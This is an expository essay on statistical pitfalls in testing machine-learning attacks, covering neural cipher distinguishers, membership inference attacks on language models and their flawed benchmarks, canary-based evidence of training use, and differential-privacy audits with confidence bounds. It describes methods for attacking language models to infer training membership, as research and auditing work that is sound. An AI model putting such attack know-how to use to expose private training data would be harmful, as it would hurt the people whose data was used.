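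When power is very low, a significant result can point the wrong way. If a distinguisher has a 55% success probability and is tested in 20 trials with a two-sided test, about one in ten significant results will be a score of 5 or less, suggesting that the distinguisher is worse than chance. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a more extreme calculation by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin for a study with 6% power. That study's significant results would overstate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average, and 24% of them would have the wrong sign.

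People often mistakenly conclude that an effect must be strong if even a tiny study could detect it. *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019) discusses this as the fallacy that "what does not kill statistical significance makes it stronger". In its example, the true effect is 0.20 standard deviations, but only estimates beyond 0.49 in either direction are significant, so every significant estimate is more than twice the size of the true effect.

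*Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) found some evidence of this pattern in 431 tests from 47 papers on how people use security technology. Extreme results were more common when power was low. The fitted line falls from an odds ratio of about 5 at zero power to about 1.6 at full power. But power explained only about 8% of the variation, and researchers may have chosen small samples partly because they expected large effects. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that underpowered comparisons between language classifiers are also likely to exaggerate differences severely.

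Exaggerated pilot results lead to follow-ups with too few trials. Suppose a researcher sees a 78% success rate in a pilot study and puts that advantage of 0.28 into the sample-size formula, which gives 20 trials. If the true success probability is 60%, the follow-up has a 13% chance of reaching significance, and when it fails, people will probably say that the original finding did not replicate. It is better to calculate the number of trials from the smallest advantage that would matter in practice, whatever the pilot found.

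Corrections for multiple testing make the exaggeration worse because they lower the power. With ten tests and a Bonferroni correction at an overall one-sided 5%, a distinguisher needs 17 correct guesses out of 20 to be significant, so every significant result would show an observed share of at least 85%. The correction is still needed, but the data used to pick out a signal should not also be used to estimate its size. The simplest way to get a fair estimate is a new run with more trials. The problem is small for RC4 because 30 million trials give nearly 100% power at any threshold used here.

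### Items that share a key and a network

Pooling the three runs treats their 600,000 guesses as independent trials, but the 200,000 items in each run share a key, and every guess in a run comes from the same trained network. This may break the independence assumption, depending on the claim.

If the claim is only that the network detects something, sharing does not invalidate the test, because without a signal each guess is still right with probability 1/2, regardless of the results on other items. The test set in the two-network version had equal numbers of both kinds, so the number of correct guesses is not exactly binomial, but this makes the test more conservative. If a network gives the same answer to 90% of items, its standard error is only 0.6 times the binomial one, and if it gives the same answer to every item, it scores exactly 50%.

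One run tests only one key, so it cannot show that a cipher leaks under keys in general. In *Breaking Indistinguishability with Transfer Learning*, Dani, Nakka and Saxena reported a network with about 99% accuracy on SPECK32/64, a small cipher that the US National Security Agency designed for cheap devices. They concluded that machine learning could break it. The network's accuracy fell to 50% on ciphertexts made with another key, which more tests under the first key could not have revealed.

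The same researchers later reversed their conclusion. Dani, Nakka and Saxena (2025), in *A Machine Learning-Based Framework for Assessing Cryptographic Indistinguishability of Lightweight Block Ciphers*, attribute accuracies of nearly 99% to networks memorising duplicated ciphertexts. To test this, they limited the random starting values used in encryption to 16 bits, which left only about 65,000 possible ciphertexts per message, so some test items also appeared in the training data. The network was right on 53.6% of 70,023 distinct test items, which would give a p-value below 10⁻⁷⁸ in a binomial test. On items it had not seen before, it was right 49.9% of the time. Recognising the 5,307 repeated items and guessing the rest would give about 53.8%, so the repeats account for the whole signal. The binomial test would have correctly ruled out luck, even though the network had learned nothing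 that applied to new ciphertexts.

Calderon and colleagues used new keys in each run, which is the right precaution and also makes it possible to check the independence assumption. If the runs differ only by sampling noise, their accuracies should have a standard deviation of about 0.11 percentage points with 200,000 items each, or 0.016 points with 10 million. A much larger spread would mean that accuracy depends on the key or the training, and the pooled interval would then be too narrow for a claim about other keys.

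A stricter analysis treats each run as a single observation and applies a t-test, which estimates the noise from the differences between runs. If three RC4 runs averaged 50.12% and differed only by the expected sampling noise, the two-sided p-value would be around 0.006. The pooled test gives a p-value below 10⁻³⁷ because it tests only whether accuracy beat chance in these particular runs. Three runs are few for a general claim about keys, and adding runs would test such a claim better than adding items to each run.

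### When the networks find nothing

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a network's failure to distinguish ciphertexts does not prove that a scheme is secure. One of their experiments shows why. They combined unpadded RSA with plaintext, so the network received an RSA ciphertext next to an unencrypted value and had to classify whether the two matched. In the two-network version, the networks' accuracies were 50.12% and 49.86%, neither significantly different from chance. Yet anyone with the public key could encrypt the visible value, compare the result with the ciphertext and be right every time. The networks did not have the public key, whereas the standard definition of security assumes the attacker has it.

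The choice of messages matters too. Calderon and colleagues compared random messages with a message of all zeros. They cite a study by Volpe and Gauthier-Umaña that used a simpler classifier and messages chosen specifically for HQC. That classifier, which assigns each ciphertext to the class of the most similar known ones, distinguished the ciphertexts of HQC's underlying encryption scheme with about 80% accuracy. The 50% result for HQC therefore applies only to the networks and messages that Calderon and colleagues used, and testing more items would not extend it to others.

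Even for a fixed attack, the advantages that cryptographers worry about are far too small to detect by testing. Detecting an advantage of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) with 80% power would take roughly 2 × 10²⁴ trials. Only mathematical analysis of the scheme can justify confidence that an advantage is that small.

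## Membership inference on language models: finding the true chance rate

In the cipher tests, the chance rate was 1/2 because the experimenters chose at random which kind of message to encrypt. Researchers who ask whether a developer trained a language model on a particular text can rarely choose the training texts at random, because the model already exists. They have to collect texts that the developer probably used and texts that it cannot have used, and the two collections may differ in ways unrelated to the model.

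Membership inference means guessing whether a text was in a model's training data. Texts in the data are called members, and all others non-members. Training makes the training texts more probable under the model, so most attacks compute a score from the probabilities the model gives to a text's words and label the text a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that an attack labels as members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it labels as members. The AUC is a common summary of performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

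### Guessers that never query the model

In 2023 and 2024, several papers reported AUCs of around 0.8 for attacks on language models. Many used the WikiMIA dataset, whose members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and whose non-members are pages from 2023 or later. The best published attack identified 43.2% of the members at an FPR of 5%.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate the same pages with "blind" attacks, which never query a model. Checking the latest date mentioned in each text caught 52.3% of the members at that FPR. A classifier that only looked at which words occurred caught 94.7%. They got similar results on seven other datasets:

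| Dataset | Measure | Best published attack | Blind attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
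| Project Gutenberg books | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of these margins are small enough to be luck. But the argument holds even if the blind attack doesn't beat the attacks that use the model, because it never sees the model and still does much better than guessing.

Some of the datasets' makers had tried to prevent this. The Gutenberg members and non-members were all first published between 1850 and 1910, but the website had changed its link endings from ".htm" to ".html" between the two collections. The LAION-MI non-members were captions that a program had translated into English, so stray Russian letters appeared almost only among the members. Even papers written one month apart differed. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting command from one conference's paper template.

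Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, reached the same conclusion independently. Their word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, where years were the words that helped it most. On the Gutenberg books, its AUC was still 0.89 after they cut the first and last tenth of each book to remove the website's own text. They counted at least ten new attack methods evaluated on datasets of this kind.

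Filtering a random split can also create a difference between members and non-members. The Pile, a public collection of training text, comes with a randomly chosen test set, and the word-counting classifier had an AUC of 0.51 on its GitHub code. Other researchers had removed test texts that overlapped heavily with the training data, so that the non-members would not be text the model had largely seen in training. After their strictest filter, the AUC rose to 0.86, because the filter left only unusual code among the non-members.

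### Significant against the wrong number

A blind classifier with a TPR of 94.7% and an FPR of 5% is right on about 95% of a balanced set. On ten members and ten non-members, it would typically get 19 of 20 right, which gives a p-value of 0.00002 against a chance rate of 1/2, even though the classifier uses no information from any language model. The p-value correctly rules out coin tossing, but a guesser without access to the model can do better than coin tossing. The chance rate has to be the success probability of the best such guesser.

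Unequal class sizes are the simplest reason the chance rate can differ from 1/2. If 70 of 100 test texts are members, someone who answers "member" every time gets 70 right, and the p-value against 1/2 is 0.00004. The chance rate for accuracy is therefore at least the share of the larger class. Averaging the accuracy on members with the accuracy on non-members gives 1/2 for anyone who gives the same answer every time, but it does not correct for a difference in dates between the two classes.

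When the classes differ in content, researchers can estimate the chance rate by training a blind classifier on some of the texts and testing it on the rest. This estimate has sampling error. Suppose an attack is right on 68 of 100 texts and the blind classifier is right on 60. The attack's p-value is 0.0002 against a chance rate of 0.50 and about 0.06 against a chance rate of 0.60. But the 95% interval for the blind classifier's accuracy is 0.50 to 0.70, so the true chance rate could be higher than the attack's score.

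If the attack and the blind classifier were tested on the same texts, we can leave out every text that both got right or both got wrong when comparing them. Suppose the attack alone was right on 18 texts and the classifier alone on 10. If the two are equally accurate, each of these 28 texts was equally likely to favour either one, so the exact binomial test applies with a chance rate of 1/2 (this is McNemar's test). The probability of 18 or more out of 28 is 0.092. If the same accuracies had come from two separate sets of 100 texts, the p-value would be about 0.15.

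A blind classifier gives only a lower limit on the chance rate, because a better one might score higher. Also, as Meeus and colleagues point out, a blind score near 100% leaves almost no room for an attack to beat it, even if the model has memorised much of its training data. A more informative test in that case is to add the attack's score to the blind classifier's inputs and see whether its predictions for new texts improve.

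### Permutation tests

A permutation test finds the chance distribution by shuffling. The researcher keeps the attack's scores fixed, reassigns the labels "member" and "non-member" at random many times, and recalculates the AUC (or any other measure) each time. If b of B shuffles give a result at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(B + 1)

The extra 1 counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible labellings. Each shuffle keeps the numbers of members and non-members the same, so the test needs no adjustment for classes of unequal size.

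It also shows how little a small sample can establish. Three members and three non-members can be labelled in only 20 ways, so even perfect separation has a p-value of 0.05. With ten of each, the AUC must be at least 0.73 for a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

Shuffling all the labels does not remove the problem with WikiMIA. Shuffling mixes old and new pages in both groups, so a guesser that uses dates scores far better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones and gets a tiny p-value. The test shows that scores and labels are related, but the dates may be the only reason.

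The shuffling should exchange only texts that were equally likely to become members. The best way to guarantee this is to pair similar texts before training and toss a coin to decide which text in each pair goes into the training data. Suppose that in five such pairs the member's score minus the non-member's is 3, 1, 4, −1 and 2, which total 9. If the attack detects nothing, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Of the 32 possible combinations of signs, 3 give a total of 9 or more, so the p-value is 3/32, or 0.094.

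### What randomised evaluations find

When members and non-members are chosen at random, most of the reported success disappears. Meeus and colleagues ran 11 attacks on six kinds of text from the Pile, with 500 members and 500 non-members of each kind. The 66 AUCs ranged from 0.468 to 0.539. For an attack that guesses, the AUC has a standard error of 0.018 at this sample size, so the highest result is about two standard errors above 0.5, and about one of 66 results would be that high by luck. Only one attack, which compared the target's probabilities with those of a second language model, scored above 0.5 on all six kinds of text. Its consistency hints at a small real signal.

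*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the random order of a model's training data to choose members and non-members. For a copy of the model saved partway through training, the members were the texts it had already been trained on, and the non-members were the later ones. Blind classifiers had AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505. Six attacks on five sizes of Pythia, an open family of models, had AUCs of 0.487 to 0.513, none significantly above 0.5.

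Those attacks used little compute. A stronger kind trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how the text's score changes. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used 128 reference models per attack, each trained on a random half of a pool of web text. The attack clearly beat chance, but its AUC was only 0.547 to 0.699 for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data.

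Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final pretraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer has published its training data. They formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and tossed a coin for each pair to decide which document to insert. The developer's own run was identical except for the inserted documents, so it showed what the model would have been like without them, which is a better reference than any real attacker would have.

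For documents inserted once, comparing the two models gave an AUC of 0.767 but identified only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. Attacks without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance. Combining evidence from several documents made it easier to detect that the collection had been used. A paired test could do so with 80% power from 13 pairs, or from 14 with a more realistic reference model trained on the same data in a different order.

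The pairs were essential because training on the inserted papers also changed the model's scores for papers it had not been trained on. Training raised the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) by 0.042 for arXiv papers that were not inserted. Inserted arXiv papers gained only 0.023 more than their partners. Anyone who took every rise as a sign of membership would have wrongly accused the developer of using thousands of papers.

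Attacks can score higher when members and non-members are matched rather than randomly assigned. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched the two groups on length, vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. A blind classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50, and the best attack averaged 0.68. This is fairly good evidence of a membership signal, provided the matching left no difference that the blind classifier's word counts missed. Deliberately mismatching the groups changed some attacks' AUCs by as much as 0.42.

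### Why report the TPR at a low FPR

An average such as accuracy or AUC can also hide which texts an attack gets right. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

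In one real example, an attack on an image classifier labelled images as members if the classifier fitted them well. It was right 60% of the time, but only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members actually were. The attack was good only at recognising non-members, and its TPR was zero at an FPR of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the full curve.

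Two methods with similar AUCs can rank in the opposite order on this measure. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026), two ways of scoring arXiv papers had AUCs of about 0.76, but at an FPR of 1% one identified 15.6% of the members and the other 7.4%.

Even a low FPR doesn't make an accusation reliable if members are rare. At the 3.8% TPR and 1% FPR that Banaei and colleagues found, 79% of accusations are right if half of the documents are members, but only 30% are right if one in ten documents is a member.

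### Five true positives and one false positive

Carlini and colleagues had 25,000 non-members. With only 100, an observed FPR of 1% means one false positive, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true FPR runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. A sample of 100 is too small to measure an FPR of 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true FPR is below 0.1% requires at least 2,995 non-members, even if the attack produces no false positives.

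Suppose an attack labels 5 of 100 members and 1 of 100 non-members as members. A paper might report this as "5% TPR at 1% FPR, five times better than chance". If the FPR were known to be exactly 1%, a random guesser with that rate would label 5 or more of the 100 members correctly with probability 0.0034, so the result would be strong evidence that the attack beats chance.

But the 1% is an estimate from one event. Fisher's exact test allows for this by taking the six positive labels as given and asking how they would fall if membership made no difference:

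P(5 or 6 of the 6 are members) = [C(100, 5) · C(100, 1) + C(100, 6)] / C(200, 6) = 0.106

The p-value is about thirty times the first one, and the result is weak evidence at best. The interval for the TPR, 1.6% to 11.3%, overlaps most of the interval for the FPR. With 1 false positive, the attack would need 7 true positives for the p-value to fall below 0.05 (to 0.032). With ten times as many texts and the same rates (50 in 1,000 against 10 in 1,000), the p-value would be below one in ten million.

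The calculation depends only on the order of the scores, so it still holds if the researchers decided in advance to use the lowest threshold that classifies just one non-member as a member. It does not hold if they tried several thresholds and reported the best.

This measure can easily produce apparent successes. Wang and colleagues report that one attack on the smallest Pythia model had a TPR of 2.5% at an FPR of 1%, which they describe as 2.5 times the random baseline. Their standard errors imply about 1,000 member and 1,000 non-member texts, so the attack had roughly 25 true positives and 10 false positives, with a p-value of about 0.008. But their table has 30 combinations of attack and model, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.25. The attack did worse on every larger model.

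Small counts also limit what a negative result can show. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, consider a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. On 1,000 training records, one false flag is expected by chance, and a p-value below 0.05 requires at least four flags. If the model leaks three records so badly that the test always flags them, the total reaches four only if the test also wrongly flags another record, so it misses the leak 37% of the time. Brännvall and colleagues want such tests to come with a stated detection limit, as medical laboratory tests do.

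### Can an attack prove that a developer used a text?

Authors and newspapers have sued AI developers for training on their work. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks can't provide the evidence such plaintiffs need, because nobody can work out an attack's false positive rate for the text in question.

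The relevant false positive rate (FPR) is how often the attack would flag this text if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times, which is far too expensive and would require data and methods that the developer keeps secret. Researchers instead run the attack on other texts that the model has not seen, but the rate for those texts can differ from the rate for this one. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which half of all possible training runs would fit one text well without having seen it, while no run would fit any other unseen text well. Researchers using the other texts would estimate an FPR of zero when the true rate for this text is 1/2.

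They also reject the usual ways of finding comparable texts. Articles published after the training data was collected differ in date from the training articles. Articles from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of them are members.

Publishing a text changes what other people write, so unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison, even though the author could have published any of them. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne" in the text of the novel, because Wikipedia discusses the published book.

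The solution that Zhang and colleagues propose is to make the random choice before publication. A newspaper could add a random nine-digit number to an article, hidden where only automated collection would pick it up. Such a planted marker is called a canary. Later, the newspaper ranks the real number among the alternatives by how probable the model finds each one, and claims that the developer used the article if the real number is among the top k. If there are N possible canaries,

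FPR ≤ k/N

At most k of the N canaries can be in the model's top k, so a canary chosen at random, independently of the model, is among them with probability at most k/N. This proof holds for any model, so nobody has to retrain it.

The newspaper can rank the real number against 99 randomly drawn alternatives instead of all billion numbers. The real number then comes first by luck with probability 1/100. *DIPBox* (2026), which tests whether one dataset was generated from another, uses the same reasoning. A new independent dataset scores more extremely than all m known ones with probability 1/(m + 1), if all were drawn in the same way.

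The bound limits false accusations but doesn't make the canary detectable. Meeus and colleagues tested random sequences planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The attack that worked best on heavily repeated sequences had an AUC of 0.70 for those planted 1,000 times and 0.54 for those planted 10 times, the latter no better than a word-counting classifier. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) randomly assigned conversations to 29 groups of 4,000 before pretraining and found that leakage also depended on how the canary's tokens were chosen.

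Canaries cannot help an author whose work is already online without one. For such work, Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of evidence, getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. If someone tries P prompts, each with U roughly equally plausible continuations, the false positive rate is about P/U. Nobody can measure U, but for several sentences of distinctive prose it is so large that coincidence is not a serious explanation.

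Their objection does not apply to researchers who control the training data, because they can decide at random what goes in. In *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, Michel, Basu and Kaufmann (2026) do this to audit privacy. They insert a canary with probability 1/2 in each round, so they know the chance rate. They then turn the attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε.

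## Testing a claimed privacy guarantee with a few trained models

Michel, Basu and Kaufmann planted canaries to test a guarantee of differential privacy, not to accuse a developer of copying. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a training algorithm produces. Developers prove the guarantee mathematically for the algorithm on paper, but the code may differ. An auditor therefore attacks the trained models and checks whether the attack succeeds more often than the guarantee allows. In the simplest kind of audit, every trial requires training a model from scratch, so it matters how few models are enough.

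### From two error rates to a bound on ε

The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. (This ε is unrelated to the advantage over chance in the cipher tests.) Take any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of models that the algorithm might produce. The guarantee is that

P(model in S, trained with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(model in S, trained without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A smaller ε is a stronger guarantee. At ε = 0.1 the record can raise the probability of any outcome by about 11%, and at ε = 8 it can multiply it by about 3,000. δ is a small extra allowance, often 10⁻⁵.

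A membership inference attack on that record labels some of the possible models "member". If S is the set of those models, the probability on the left is the attack's TPR and the one on the right is its FPR. So TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and rearranging gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR)

An attack with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5% therefore shows that ε is at least 2.3. The models that the attack labels "non-member" give a second bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate, 1 − TPR. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) follows the usual practice of reporting the larger of the two, or zero if neither is positive.

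The formula uses the true error rates, but the auditor has only counts. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without it, and the attack labels one model in the first group "member" and none in the second. The observed TPR is 0.001 and the observed FPR is 0. Using these in the formula means dividing by zero, which gives an infinite ε and would mean that the algorithm offers no privacy. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) warn against treating observed rates as the true ones, and point out that a couple more trials could remove the evidence entirely.

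The remedy is to compute the bound from a lower confidence limit for the TPR and an upper confidence limit for the FPR. Because the bound rises with the TPR and falls with the FPR, these limits give the smallest bound that still fits the data. In the example, the limits are 0.0025% for the TPR and 0.37% for the FPR. The bound is zero because the TPR limit is below the FPR limit. With no false positives, the attack would need nine true positives in 1,000 to show that ε is above zero.

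*Empirical Auditing of Edge-Private Graph Generators* (2026) explains that both limits have to hold at once. Two one-sided 97.5% Clopper–Pearson limits therefore give a 95% bound on ε, by the same reasoning as the Bonferroni correction. Taking the larger of the two formulas' values requires no further correction, because both formulas use the same pair of limits.

### A claimed ε of 0.21

Tramèr and colleagues audited the published code for Backpropagation Clipping, a method of training neural networks with differential privacy. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The claimed privacy guarantee was about 30 times better than the state of the art at the time.

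The auditors took one image of a digit, gave it a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, and added it to the 60,000 training images. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. The attack guessed "member", meaning that a model had been trained with the image, if the model's loss on the image, a measure of how badly the model fits it, was below 2.64. The auditors had chosen the image and the threshold using earlier models, which they threw away so that the choice couldn't bias the result.

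The attack produced 174 false positives and 4,922 true positives. If ε were 0.21, the TPR could be at most about 1.23 times the FPR. An FPR of 0.174% would then allow about 216 true positives in 100,000, not 4,922.

The observed rates give ln((0.04922 − 0.00001)/0.00174), or 3.34. For the formal bound, Tramèr and colleagues chose an extremely strict confidence level, with a joint p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. At that level the FPR is at most 274 in 100,000 and the TPR at least 4,491 in 100,000, so

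ε > ln((0.04491 − 0.00001)/0.00274) ≈ 2.79

At the ordinary 95% level, the same counts give a bound of about 3.2.

The attack missed 95% of the models trained with the image, and only 52.4% of its labels were right. Its results still refuted the claimed privacy guarantee because false positives were so rare.

Tramèr and colleagues add that 1,000 models would have been enough to refute the claim at 99% confidence. They estimate that training these would take eight hours on one graphics processor, at two models a minute, which implies 1,000 in total, or 500 of each kind. They are right, because a typical run of that size would have about 25 true positives and one false positive, and this gives a bound of about 0.6 at 99% confidence, above the claimed value. They trained the other 199,000 models to get a bound ten times the claimed value and, as they acknowledge, to make a nicer figure.

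The cause was a bug in how the code calculated the noise. Methods of this kind limit, or "clip", each training example's influence and add random noise in proportion to that limit. The code averaged the losses over a batch of 4,096 examples, so each example's contribution was already divided by 4,096 before clipping. It then divided by 4,096 again when calculating the noise, so it added 4,096 times too little. The developers accepted the finding. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes.

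### The most that a given number of models can show

Suppose an auditor can afford ten models of each kind, and the attack labels all 20 correctly. With no errors in ten trials, the lower limit for the TPR is 0.025^(1/10), or 0.692, and the upper limit for the FPR is 0.308. The bound, ignoring δ, is

ε > ln(0.692/0.308) ≈ 0.81

This is enough to refute a claim of 0.21 but not a claim of 1, even though no attack could have done better.

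With n models of each kind, the best possible bound is about ln(n/3.7) when n is large, so using ten times as many models raises it by only 2.3.

| Models of each kind | Largest ε that a perfect attack can show at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 5.60 |
| 10,000 | 7.90 |

Many practical guarantees are too weak for such an audit to refute with few models. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results from 2022 in which training an image classifier to more than 80% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs required an ε of about 8. Refuting a claim of 8 would take a perfect attack on about 11,000 models of each kind. A bound of 3 from 100 models of each kind may therefore reflect the number of models more than the algorithm.

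### A joint posterior for the two error rates

In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) tried to learn more from the same number of models. They put a Jeffreys prior on each error rate. After the attack, the posterior is Beta(FN + 1/2, TP + 1/2) for the FNR and Beta(FP + 1/2, TN + 1/2) for the FPR, where FN, TP, FP and TN are the counts of false negatives, true positives, false positives and true negatives. Because the two groups of models are separate, the joint posterior is the product of these two distributions. It can be pictured as a hill above a square, with the FNR along one side and the FPR along the other.

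The privacy region for a given ε contains every pair of error rates in that square that an attack could have if the guarantee held. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the region is the diagonal on which FNR + FPR = 1, where the attack does no better than guessing. As ε grows, the region spreads towards the corners. The posterior probability that ε is below some value is the share of the joint posterior distribution of FNR and FPR that lies in the region for that value. A 90% credible interval runs from the ε whose region holds 5% of that distribution to the ε whose region holds 95%.

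In their example, an attack on 200 models, 100 of each kind, makes 35 false negatives and 25 false positives. They report that separate Jeffreys intervals for the two error rates give a 90% interval for ε of 0.295 to 1.489, and that the joint posterior narrows it to 0.522 to 1.268. Both lower limits appear to be too low. Their formulas, applied to the same counts, give about 0.48 to 1.45 for the separate intervals and 0.67 to 1.28 for the joint posterior. The joint posterior narrows the interval by about 37% either way, so the apparent error does not affect their argument.

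They also tested the method on image and text classifiers, with 1,000 models in each test. Where Clopper–Pearson gave a finite interval, the interval from the joint posterior was 34% to 40% narrower. In a simulation of an attack that is right 60% of the time, estimating ε to within 0.15 at 90% confidence took about 1,500 models with Clopper–Pearson and just over 500 with the joint posterior.

### How much of the gain comes from the prior

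The new method treats the error rates jointly and adds a prior. The two effects can be roughly separated using the published results, because Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues also tried Jeffreys intervals, which use a prior but treat each error rate separately. Those intervals were only 4% to 16% narrower than the Clopper–Pearson ones, so most of the reduction in width came from the joint treatment.

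That part of the gain needs no prior. The separate method assumes that the TPR and the FPR are both at their worst limits at the same time, which is unlikely. An interval for the ratio itself allows for this. With n models of each kind, the standard error of ln(TPR/FPR) is approximately

√(1/TP − 1/n + 1/FP − 1/n)

where TP and FP are counts. For the 200-model example this is 0.188, and the 90% interval is 0.65 to 1.26, almost the same as the joint posterior's. For the simulated attack, the formula gives about 520 models, so it accounts for practically all of the saving from 1,500 to 500. The method is known as the Katz interval and dates from 1978.

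The prior matters much more when an error count is zero, which is common in audits because the best attacks make few false positives. Take the perfect attack on ten models of each kind again. An exact joint test is possible here without a prior. If ε is the true value and δ is 0, the probability of labelling all 20 models correctly is highest when the TPR and 1 − FPR are both e^ε/(1 + e^ε). Setting that probability to 0.05 gives

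(e^ε/(1 + e^ε))²⁰ = 0.05, so ε ≈ 1.82

The table compares this with the other 95% lower bounds for the same result.

| | Error rates treated separately | Error rates treated jointly |
|---|---|---|
| No prior (exact) | 0.81 | 1.82 |
| Uniform priors | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Jeffreys priors | 1.28 | 2.51 |

Joint treatment raises the bound from 0.81 to 1.82, and the Jeffreys priors raise it further to 2.51. These priors put extra weight on error rates near zero, which imply a large ε. When the attack has made no errors, the data provide no evidence against that extra weight.

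The last step would be hard to defend in an accusation. If a developer truthfully claims ε = 2.5 and the algorithm leaks as much as that allows, a strong attack could label each model correctly with probability 0.924. It would then get all 20 right 21% of the time. Whenever that happened, the auditor would report a "95%" lower bound of 2.51 and wrongly accuse the developer. Training more models wouldn't lower the rate of false accusations, which is about 23% with 1,000 models of each kind.

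The method also gives positive lower limits when the attack provides no information about membership. In one of their audits, of image classifiers with a proven ε of 10, the attack labelled every model a member. The 90% credible interval was still 0.098 to 5.9, while the Clopper–Pearson interval was zero to infinity. In another, the attack flagged 35.9% of members and 36.6% of non-members, and the credible lower limit was 0.0054. This happens because ε cannot be negative and is exactly zero only on a line through the square, which holds almost none of the posterior. If an algorithm leaks nothing, this method will therefore give a lower limit above zero in nearly every audit.

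Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues say an advantage of their method is that it gives "meaningful" intervals where the other methods' intervals run from zero to infinity. I think those "meaningful" intervals deserve the least trust. Their headline results include two of them, one based on two true positives and no false positives among 1,000 models, and the other on a single true negative.

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found it unclear whether the Bayesian calculation yields a statistically sound lower bound. They called the comparison with Clopper–Pearson "slightly unfair" because the two intervals have different interpretations. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, call a bound valid only if its coverage reaches the stated level for every value of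 the parameter. The credible bound does not meet this standard near ε = 0 or when an attack makes no errors.

A developer can still reasonably use a credible bound to estimate how much their own training leaks, especially when every count is above about ten and the prior hardly matters. Accusing someone of breaking a guarantee requires a bound with guaranteed coverage. The exact joint test is one option if the auditor chooses it beforehand, but it suits only attacks that rarely make either kind of error. The attack on Backpropagation Clipping was right so rarely that this test would have shown an ε of at most 0.10, well below the claimed value that the attack refuted.

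### Estimating the strength of the attack

The upper end of the credible interval does not limit how much the algorithm leaks, because it describes only what this attack can extract from this record. A weak attack makes many errors, and the joint posterior then concentrates on small values of ε, although a better attack might reveal a much larger one.

Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks*, add a parameter s for attack strength. At s = 1 the attack is the strongest that the guarantee permits, and at s = 0 it could be anywhere in the privacy region, including on the diagonal. They put priors on both ε and s and estimate them together using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws random samples from a posterior that has no simple formula. The method can combine attacks on several records, so the auditor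 need not discard weak attacks.

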